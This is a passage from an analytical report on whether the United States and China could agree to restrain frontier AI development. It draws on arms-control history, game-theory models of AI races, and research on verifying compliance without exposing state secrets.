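The two countries checked compliance with satellites, exchanges of data and inspections at short notice. At certain sites, inspectors kept watch day and night and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped the permanent watch but kept regular inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western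 support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement in force.

Politically, START is probably the closest precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China, since two rivals restrained themselves without trusting each other. But each side had more warheads than it needed to deter the other, and could give some up at little risk. The governments also owned all the weapons, and a missile, unlike an AI model, can't be copied in minutes.

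States that join the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969, so joining required it to give up little. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty but secretly ran a very large weapons programme, which the other members could not confirm until defectors described it.

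Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information. A change now looks unlikely because, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, governments would find it hard to agree on new obligations in the current political climate.

Small AI models pose much of this problem too, because harmless and dangerous work can use the same equipment and look alike from outside. Training a frontier model is easier to detect as long as it still requires a large data centre. Once someone has copied the finished model, finding the copy is roughly as hard for a government as finding a hidden laboratory.

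**The Iran nuclear deal.** An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. As with the Soviet biological programme, the revelation came from outside the formal system, but this time the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, could go to Iran and establish what had happened. After years of sanctions and negotiations, Iran agreed with six powers in 2015 to keep its uranium enrichment far below weapons grade and accept close monitoring, in return for sanctions relief. If Iran seriously broke the deal, any one of the other parties could bring back UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return.

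The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Nothing in the deal penalised the United States for this. Iran kept complying for a time, then exceeded one limit after another. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. When UN sanctions returned that September, very little of the deal was left to enforce.

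A cap on uranium enrichment is quite similar to a cap on the compute used to train a model, since both allow civilian work up to a set level at known sites. The politics are less similar, because in the Iran deal six powers, including the strongest states in the world, were restraining a weaker one, while an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the strongest states themselves. The Iran deal also shows that a penalty matters little if it does not apply to the party most able to withdraw.

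**The Baruch Plan.** In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would have had broad inspection powers, and no state could have vetoed punishment for a breach. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto.

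Both plans for controlling nuclear weapons would have left one side exposed. Under the American Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check anyone else. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. If the United States proposed freezing AI development while it held most of the world's compute, China could object for much the same reason the Soviet Union did. The comparison is imperfect because the United States leads in AI but has no monopoly, and China already has advanced models.

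### Where AI differs from all of them

AI is harder to limit than most weapons because it has civilian value. Unlike scrapping a warhead, restricting a general-purpose model might slow down a hospital or a software company. Governments also cannot easily separate a model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them.

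Private developers add another difficulty, because a government has to make promises on behalf of companies it may not control well. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests this is manageable. Its organisation can send inspectors to any of the 193 member states, and they visit commercial chemical plants. The convention did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after joining, and the other members responded by suspending some of Syria's rights. Wasil and colleagues also point out that the chemical and nuclear organisations help members use these technologies peacefully, which gives states a reason to join. Offering access to AI could also encourage states to join, although it might strengthen a rival.

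The slow pace of negotiation may be a bigger obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union opened formal negotiations on START in 1982 and signed the treaty nine years later. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would rise almost 4,000-fold in nine years. A treaty that negotiators began drafting today could be obsolete well before they finished it.

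The most serious difference is that the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting advantage. In the example of the two rivals, the cheater gains 5 once and then suffers because the other side retaliates. But if one year of cheating gave it a lead that the other could never overcome, retaliation would be impossible, and the cheater might collect 5 every year, against 3 for keeping the agreement. No value of $w$ would then make restraint worthwhile. Nobody knows whether AI can give a state that kind of lead, and states have often caught up after a rival developed a new weapon, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. But a government that thinks its rival might gain such a lead first may still refuse to hold back, even though both countries would be safer if they both did.

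## When is restraint in a country's own interest?

A government may refuse to hold back on AI because it expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does. Or it may want both sides to hold back but doubt that its rival will. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard game for each situation. An agreement that works in one may fail in the other.

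### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. This table ranks the four results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and each pair gives country A's rank, then country B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
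| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B pauses, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2. This is the only outcome in which neither country could gain by changing its own choice. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) proves that identical players fall into this kind of trap exactly when each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all showed restraint. Whether AI development is such a trap therefore depends on its payoffs.

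The trust game, which most writers call the stag hunt, comes from a story about two hunters. Together they can catch a stag, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other stays, but if one leaves, the other goes hungry waiting for the stag.

| Trust game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing.

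Suppose the two countries sign a treaty to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would want to break the treaty even if it were certain that the other would comply, so the treaty would need penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a trust game, each would want to comply as long as the other did. The treaty would then be self-enforcing, meaning that each country would prefer to keep it, given how the other would respond to a violation. The governments would still need good evidence of each other's conduct, but the penalties could be much weaker.

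*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues formally that the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the paper's model, a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone always becomes less secure. The paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and AI that pursues the wrong goals as a future one. But the security formula leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do. If that harm were included, racing might no longer be the better choice.

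### How the cost of catastrophe changes the game

In an illustrative example, two equally capable countries are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically important field. Each country can either race or pause to make its system safer. A safe win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a catastrophe $-C$ to both countries. The winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused.

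If both countries race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80% chance. Because a country that pauses can still win, pausing in this example means developing AI more carefully rather than giving it up.

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth $0.8 \times (0.85 - 0.15C)$, or $0.68 - 0.12C$, so pausing is better once $C$ exceeds 1.5.

If the rival races, pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, while the country's chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 20%. Racing is then worth $0.425 - 0.15C$ and pausing is worth $0.2 - 0.12C$, so pausing is better only if $C$ exceeds 7.5.

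| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if $C=1$ | Payoff if $C=4$ | Payoff if $C=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Pause | Race | 0.08 | −0.28 | −0.88 |
| Race | Race | 0.275 | −0.175 | −0.925 |

When $C$ is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is between 1.5 and 7.5, they are in a trust game. When it is 9, each country does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

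The thresholds also depend on how bad it is to lose. If a loser that avoids catastrophe gets 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds fall to 0.75 and 4.95. Countries could make restraint easier by agreeing in advance to share the benefits of AI, provided each believed the winner would share them.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result in a model for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They compare the cost of the extra risk, $c$, with the expected gain from racing alone:

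$$(0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

$A$ is the value of getting AGI first, $B$ is the value of getting it second, and $x$ is the chance that a careful country beats a racing one. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from racing against a careful country is larger than $c$, and in a trust game if it is smaller. With $A$ at 1, $B$ at 0 and $x$ at 0.2, the gain is 0.3.

Mutual racing stays stable in the RAND model however bad the catastrophe, because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries face the full extra risk as soon as either one races. A country that pauses alone therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In the worked example, by contrast, pausing alone makes the world slightly safer, because there is no catastrophe if the pausing country wins. A government deciding whether to pause first would need to know which assumption is more realistic. Another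 RAND author, Root (2026), finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

### Leaders, laggards and uncertainty

Research on these races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The safer the winner, the lower the chance of disaster. All the teams have the same level of "enmity", meaning how much each minds another team succeeding.

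Suppose that two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and that ability and caution matter about equally. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows how able any team is, and 67% if everyone knows, because teams that know they are close together cut safety to get ahead. If the teams are half as hostile, the chances fall to zero and 42%. With five fully hostile teams, they are 80% and 83%.

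In this model, a disaster can never be worse than losing to a fully hostile rival. A team that sees its opponent's victory as the worst possible result has little reason to be careful. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, changed this by letting the cost of a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. They ask when two states would each find it in their interest to pause work on superintelligence, and use four variables:

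- The **capability gap** measures how far one country is ahead, taking account of computing power, research progress and economic size.
- The **winner's advantage**, $W$, runs from 0 to 1. A loser that avoids catastrophe gets $1-W$.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** is $C$, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty**, $\sigma$, makes the result of the race less predictable.

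These variables produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds.

| World | Stable result | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The cost of catastrophe is high |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | The cost is moderate and the countries are fairly close |
| Preemption | Both race | The cost is low, especially when the countries are close |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | One country is well ahead and the cost is moderate |

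For two equal countries, the formulas in the appendix give the same thresholds as the worked example if a lone racer wins 80% of the time. But Roussel and colleagues derive the lone racer's chances from $\sigma$, and in their model more uncertainty makes restraint much easier. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, a lone racer wins about 82% of the time, and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. When $\sigma$ is 0.2, it wins only 68% of the time, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

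Roussel and colleagues interpret $\sigma$ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but that does not quite match their formulas, in which one of the two countries always wins. A higher $\sigma$ makes restraint easier because it reduces the advantage a country gains from extra speed. If governments doubted that superintelligence was possible, they might also doubt that a pause was worthwhile.

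A large capability gap gives the two countries different incentives. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1, the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader is likely to win even if it is careful, so it prefers to pause once $C$ exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. It races until $C$ reaches about 3.6, above which both countries pause.

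If the American lead in compute gives the United States a large lead in capability, China would have the stronger reason to break a pause. An American offer to pause first might then be safer for the United States than it sounds, but it would not be enough to persuade China to join. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency toward unsafe development among players who fell behind.

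Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, but think growing concern about AI is making a pause more plausible. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their formulas support a narrower claim, because a country that "pauses" in the model still has a chance of building superintelligence safely. A real moratorium that stopped all progress would remove that chance, so governments might find it less attractive.

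### When rivals can change speed

In most of these models, each side chooses only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed rate $g$, while a racing company advances its AI at a rate of 1. Since $g$ is less than 1, racing eventually takes AI beyond what anyone knows how to make safe. From then on, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk can grow as AI moves further ahead of safety.

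The companies do not have to stop to avoid this risk. They can advance at the same rate as safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. A company's profits rise at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and fall at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find three ranges:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
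- From there up to $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

If $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and safety advances at half the speed of a racing company, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of the company's speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because companies give up less growth by waiting for safety to advance. This suggests governments could prepare for an agreement by funding safety research, even before they trust each other.

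The middle range resembles the trust game. In the lowest range, both companies make more money if they both race than if they both pace, even after allowing for the risk, which makes the game a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They would gain nothing from an agreement to slow down, although it might still benefit everyone else.

Restraint is harder when companies can keep new models secret until release, a case Fudenberg and Koh also consider. If safety advances at half of full speed and a company races in secret for six months before its rival finds out, it gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough (Fudenberg and Koh prove this for cases where the risk stays below a ceiling). In the lowest range, pacing fails with any delay, while in the highest range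 it can survive even a long one. With any delay, mutual racing is also possible at every level of risk.

These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information made a race more dangerous, because the information in their model was about the teams' abilities, and no team could respond to what another did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can see that its rival has broken the pace and start racing in return. An agreement between states would probably need information about rivals' actions more than about their abilities, although inspectors looking for violations might also learn how close the race is.

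Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The problem of a secret head start carries over, as does the value of faster safety research. The numerical boundaries do not, because they depend on how companies make profits. Restraint should also be easier for states, because a company in the model loses only its future profits in a disaster, while a government would have to consider its citizens' lives and its own survival.

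Other differences between companies and governments make restraint harder for governments. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, falling behind gradually reduces a company's profits, whereas a government may fear that it would lose its independence. A company also earns nothing from an AI model until it releases it, but an army or intelligence agency could use one in secret, so it might have more reason to hide its work. Their model also leaves out the harm that a secret AI model could cause before its release.

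### Do the assumptions fit the United States and China?

Many arguments for racing depend on the idea that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for this. Superintelligence would have to increase military power very suddenly, since other countries could keep up with gradual improvement, and it would have to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. If either condition failed, the loser would keep much of its security and there would be less pressure to race.

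Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is a mistake even if both conditions hold. A country that expected its rival to gain such power might attack the project before it was finished. A system strong enough to defeat a nuclear power would also be extremely dangerous to its developers if they lost control of it. They therefore think informed governments are in a trust game. Their argument is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful, but it is less persuasive to a government that expects smaller gains from AI and thinks it can control the risks.

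Treating each country as a single player is also a simplification. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians face a presidential election every four years, so a policy that serves the country in the long run may not serve the people in power. A company may want to keep racing when its government would prefer to pause. Treating the contest as one between two countries seems more reasonable for now, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. But if a third country could catch up during a pause, both would have less reason to hold back.

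Most of these models also assume that the players agree about the risks. In the worked example, suppose one government puts $C$ at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried government will race whatever the other does. If the more worried government knows this, it expects −0.28 from pausing and −0.175 from racing, so it races too. One sceptical government is enough to start a race the other would have preferred to avoid. Better evidence about the danger might therefore help only if both governments believed it.

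### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the opposing view, that a country, usually the United States, should try to reach AGI first because this serves its national interest. On this view, the country should avoid rules that slow its own frontier development and try to slow its competitors. American controls on chip exports to China fit the aim of slowing competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the view faces severe problems even if one accepts much of its supporters' outlook.

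A low risk of catastrophe would be one good reason to race. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. But median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%, and nobody has a reliable way to check any of these figures. If racing caused a catastrophe 1% of the time in the worked example, instead of 15%, the thresholds would rise from 1.5 to 36.5 and from 7.5 to 147.5.

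Someone who thinks a catastrophe would mean human extinction might still put $C$ above 36.5. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes this argument with a model in which a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. In that model, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and a 1% chance is enough if it would be 99 times as bad. A government that expects serious but recoverable accidents would put $C$ much lower, and racing could then be rational.

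If the risk is low enough, racing may be better for both sides. In the AI race experiment, two players who ignored safety earned 2 points each per round, while two careful players earned 1 each. Over a whole race, two careful players could expect 59 points each, and two careless players 68 before accident losses. By these figures, mutual caution gave a higher expected score only when a careless player's chance of losing everything exceeded about 13%.

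Another reason to race is that the rival will race anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival deploy it first. If the two countries' systems are equally dangerous, both countries face the same risk of catastrophe whichever deploys first. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out of the comparison, and greater harm does not discourage either country from deploying. Tan calls the conditions in which countries deploy AGI despite expecting to be worse off a "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

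Tan's comparison explains why fear may fail to stop a race that is already under way. But it leaves out the case where neither country deploys AGI, so it cannot show that the countries would break an agreement not to deploy it. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues study an earlier decision, when countries can still choose whether to race.

A government may also believe that its rival is less careful. Tan calls the resulting incentive to race a "saviour premium", because the government thinks it can protect everyone by winning. This incentive grows with the severity of the catastrophe. In the worked example, suppose a government thinks that its own racing would cause a catastrophe 15% of the time and its rival's 30% of the time. If the rival races, the government does better by racing too, however large $C$ is. But if the rival pauses, pausing is still better once $C$ exceeds 1.5.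 This distrust therefore makes a race much harder to stop, but it doesn't give either country a reason to break a pause that both are keeping.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what happens when each company would like to stop if its rival did, but suspects that the rival will never stop. With low trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may both stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can make an early stop less likely, because a company that can quickly see its rival stop may wait for it to stop first. This effect ends once detection becomes fast enough.

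The more a country fears a catastrophe, the less it needs to trust its rival before pausing. Suppose a government in the worked example, with the original numbers, is unsure whether its rival will pause. If $C$ is 4, it should pause if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that its rival will too. That threshold rises to 73% if $C$ is 2, and to almost 100% if $C$ is only just above 1.5.

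## Can rivals prove compliance without exposing their secrets?

Even if two countries would both prefer to slow AI development, each still needs to know whether the other is doing so. Each could let the other's inspectors in, but an inspector checking that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how the country trains its permitted ones, or which building to attack in a war. Political scientists call this conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets the transparency-security trade-off.

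### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets to explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power without the expense. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a country could prove its compliance by giving inspectors all the access they needed.

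In the model, country A wants to prevent country B from developing a new weapon. In each period, A either offers B a settlement or takes costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and then whether to work on the weapon in secret. Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and works on the weapon.

For a deal to hold, cheating has to be a bad bet for B. If the periods are short enough to ignore the delay between them, B complies when

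$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in one period, and $\tau$ is the chance that A detects a project that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the most A can offer B for complying, which B loses if A detects the project or the weapon appears. $G$ is B's gain from having the weapon, and $k$ is the cost of working on it. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, $S$ is 10, $G$ is 30 and $k$ is 1, the deal requires $\tau$ to be at least 37.5%. If A's spies and satellites already provide that chance of detection, the countries need no inspections. If they provide only 20%, B has to allow inspections.

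But inspections also must not teach A so much that it would do better by attacking or outbuilding B than by keeping the deal. Suppose A would reach that point once inspections were thorough enough to give a 30% chance of detection. No level of inspection would then satisfy both countries. If a better design raised the limit to 50%, any level between 37.5% and 50% would work. (In the full model, what inspectors learn also changes some of the other values, but a deal still has to meet both requirements.)

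In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. This is because A would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. The assumption about A's response may fail for AI, since a country that had paused its projects might have lost staff and momentum, and so respond more slowly than if it had never signed.

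The trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets is worse when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, because inspectors have to look in more places and more closely. It is also worse when a country keeps other secrets at the same sites. This may be why the Iran nuclear deal gave inspectors thorough access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases.

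### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside Iraq, and had learned of most of the biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

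To be confident that Iraq had no hidden weapons, inspectors would have had to search Saddam's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That is hard to know, since some American officials wanted to remove him for other reasons.

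Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could report on ships that took years to build. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, since a country could quickly call up conscripts and turn civilian aircraft factories to military production. Allied inspectors had supervised such limits in defeated Germany. Britain refused similar inspections at home because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. A government that had exaggerated its progress in AI might also resist inspectors to hide its weakness.

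The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos from space. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to track. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, but then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed inspecting a single missile factory, using a sensor that could identify the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, decided that their military was mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

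Of the three cases, this treaty is the most encouraging for AI, because a better design made inspections acceptable to governments that had rejected them. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds, so the design may not be the only reason the governments changed their minds. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

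### Where AI fits among dual-use technologies

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory, published in 2023, uses two scales. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see. The two scales give four combinations:

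| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements possible with few or no inspections, as with warships |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Agreements possible with close inspections, as with nuclear technology | Worst prospects, as with cyber weapons and drones |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Five fell at some point into the group where arms control is hardest, and the only agreement on any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They expect AI to belong to the same group. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and AI is spreading through so many products and weapons that access to one system could reveal much about others. For this reason, they predict that attempts to control military AI will fail even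 once its effects are better understood. Governments could regulate conduct instead of capabilities, but they could then act only after someone had broken the rule. The reported understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military operations is a rule of this kind.

The prediction is persuasive for a ban on military AI, but less so for a limit on frontier development, which could cover both civilian and military projects so that inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to limit only military ones. That would have harmed the civilian economy, as would a cap on all large AI training projects.

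*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe. It expects workable compromises between transparency and security for most of the agreements it considers, because the most powerful AI requires enormous amounts of compute and highly visible buildings, whereas someone can write a cyber weapon on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware.

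Observing a data centre from outside does not reveal what its chips are computing, so the Oxford report concludes that intelligence gathering alone would not be enough to verify compliance with rules on AI development. Inspectors or monitoring devices would have to go inside, where the same chips may serve a bank, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency.

### What an inspector might learn

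A rival's gain from an inspection would depend on what it saw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts model weights, algorithms, and training and user data among the industry's most sensitive information. Daley adds that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Verifying a limit on development would not require disclosing all of this information.

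| Information | What a rival could do with it | Would a limit on development require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Copy the model and run it | Not for a cap on compute. A rule about dangerous abilities would require tests on the model, but not a copy of it |
| Training methods | Build better models with the same chips | Partly. Inspectors may need evidence of which code ran |
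| Data-centre layouts and chip locations | Plan sabotage or a cyberattack, or estimate military capacity | Yes, for almost any cap on compute |
| Customer data | Steal business secrets or identify government users | Not its content, but inspectors need to tell customer use from training |

A cap on compute would expose fewer secrets than a rule about what models can do. Inspectors could start enforcing a cap by checking the number of chips, how they are connected and how heavily the developer uses them. A rule about abilities would also require them to establish which models, data and code the developer used, so that they could test them. But a compute cap weakens as training becomes more efficient, so negotiators may have to choose between a rule that protects more secrets and one that reduces more of the danger.

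Even to enforce a compute cap, inspectors would need to know something about the work itself, because a developer could split a large training project among several data centres and they would have to tell whether the parts belonged to the same model. Several groups are working on ways to answer such questions without revealing the underlying information. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that outsiders check a narrow set of claims while developers withhold their weights, training data and customer data. Amodo develops verification tools, so it has a stake in the idea. Baker and colleagues think such methods could eventually work, but warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them.

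Locations are harder to keep secret because inspectors need to know where the chips are. Companies may tolerate disclosing them, but armed forces that depend on AI would not want a rival to have a complete list of targets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from data centres used for other work. Governments could start doing this before they agree on anything else. It would make later inspections easier, although it would not help with sites that already mix military and civilian work.

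### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training project that uses more than a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Each could continue developing AI but would have less reason to fear a surprise. Daley thinks the agreement could appeal to both countries only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

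Daley draws three warnings from the history of arms control. The evidence that proves compliance often can't be separated from secrets. Tools that improve monitoring can also improve spying. How much doubt to accept is a political decision, even when governments describe it as technical.

Fear of spying and doubts about compliance can reinforce each other. Suppose China restricts its reports on chip use because it fears that American analysts could work out a laboratory's research schedule from them. The United States would then be less certain that China was complying and might demand more access, which would increase China's fear of spying. Better software could help American analysts detect violations in the limited data, but it could also help them infer more secrets. China would have to consider what future software might find in records it had already handed over.

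Vaynman studied this danger in an earlier article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. It argues that states need "demonstrable control", which means the inspected country must be able to limit what a monitoring tool collects and confirm that the limit works. The country can fix a camera's resolution and direction, but it cannot stop a human inspector from looking around or remembering what they saw. Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely, because they observe from outside and need no access. She expects AI monitoring tools to make agreements less likely, because the country using them would not want to reveal how its analysis software works, and its rival would not know what the software could infer.

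Disputes over how much verification is enough predate AI governance. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and they left underground tests out of the treaty they signed that year. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible.

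To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what others collected and kept. Scientists from both countries would test the systems before negotiators took fixed positions. Daley admits that nobody knows whether a determined government could defeat this separation. The selective sensor that helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible offers some hope.

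### What rivals can share safely

Rivals can also cooperate on research without inspecting each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether cooperation in each of four areas could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage.

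Bucknall and colleagues judge shared protocols, meaning agreed safety procedures, and verification research more suitable. Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into a common form. For example, a shared definition of an AI incident, which the planned US-China incident channel needs, would reveal almost nothing about either country's models. Verification research on measuring training compute is also unlikely to make models more capable. It still carries some risk, because engineers may have to discuss sensitive details of their chips, and one side could hide a flaw in the tools that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

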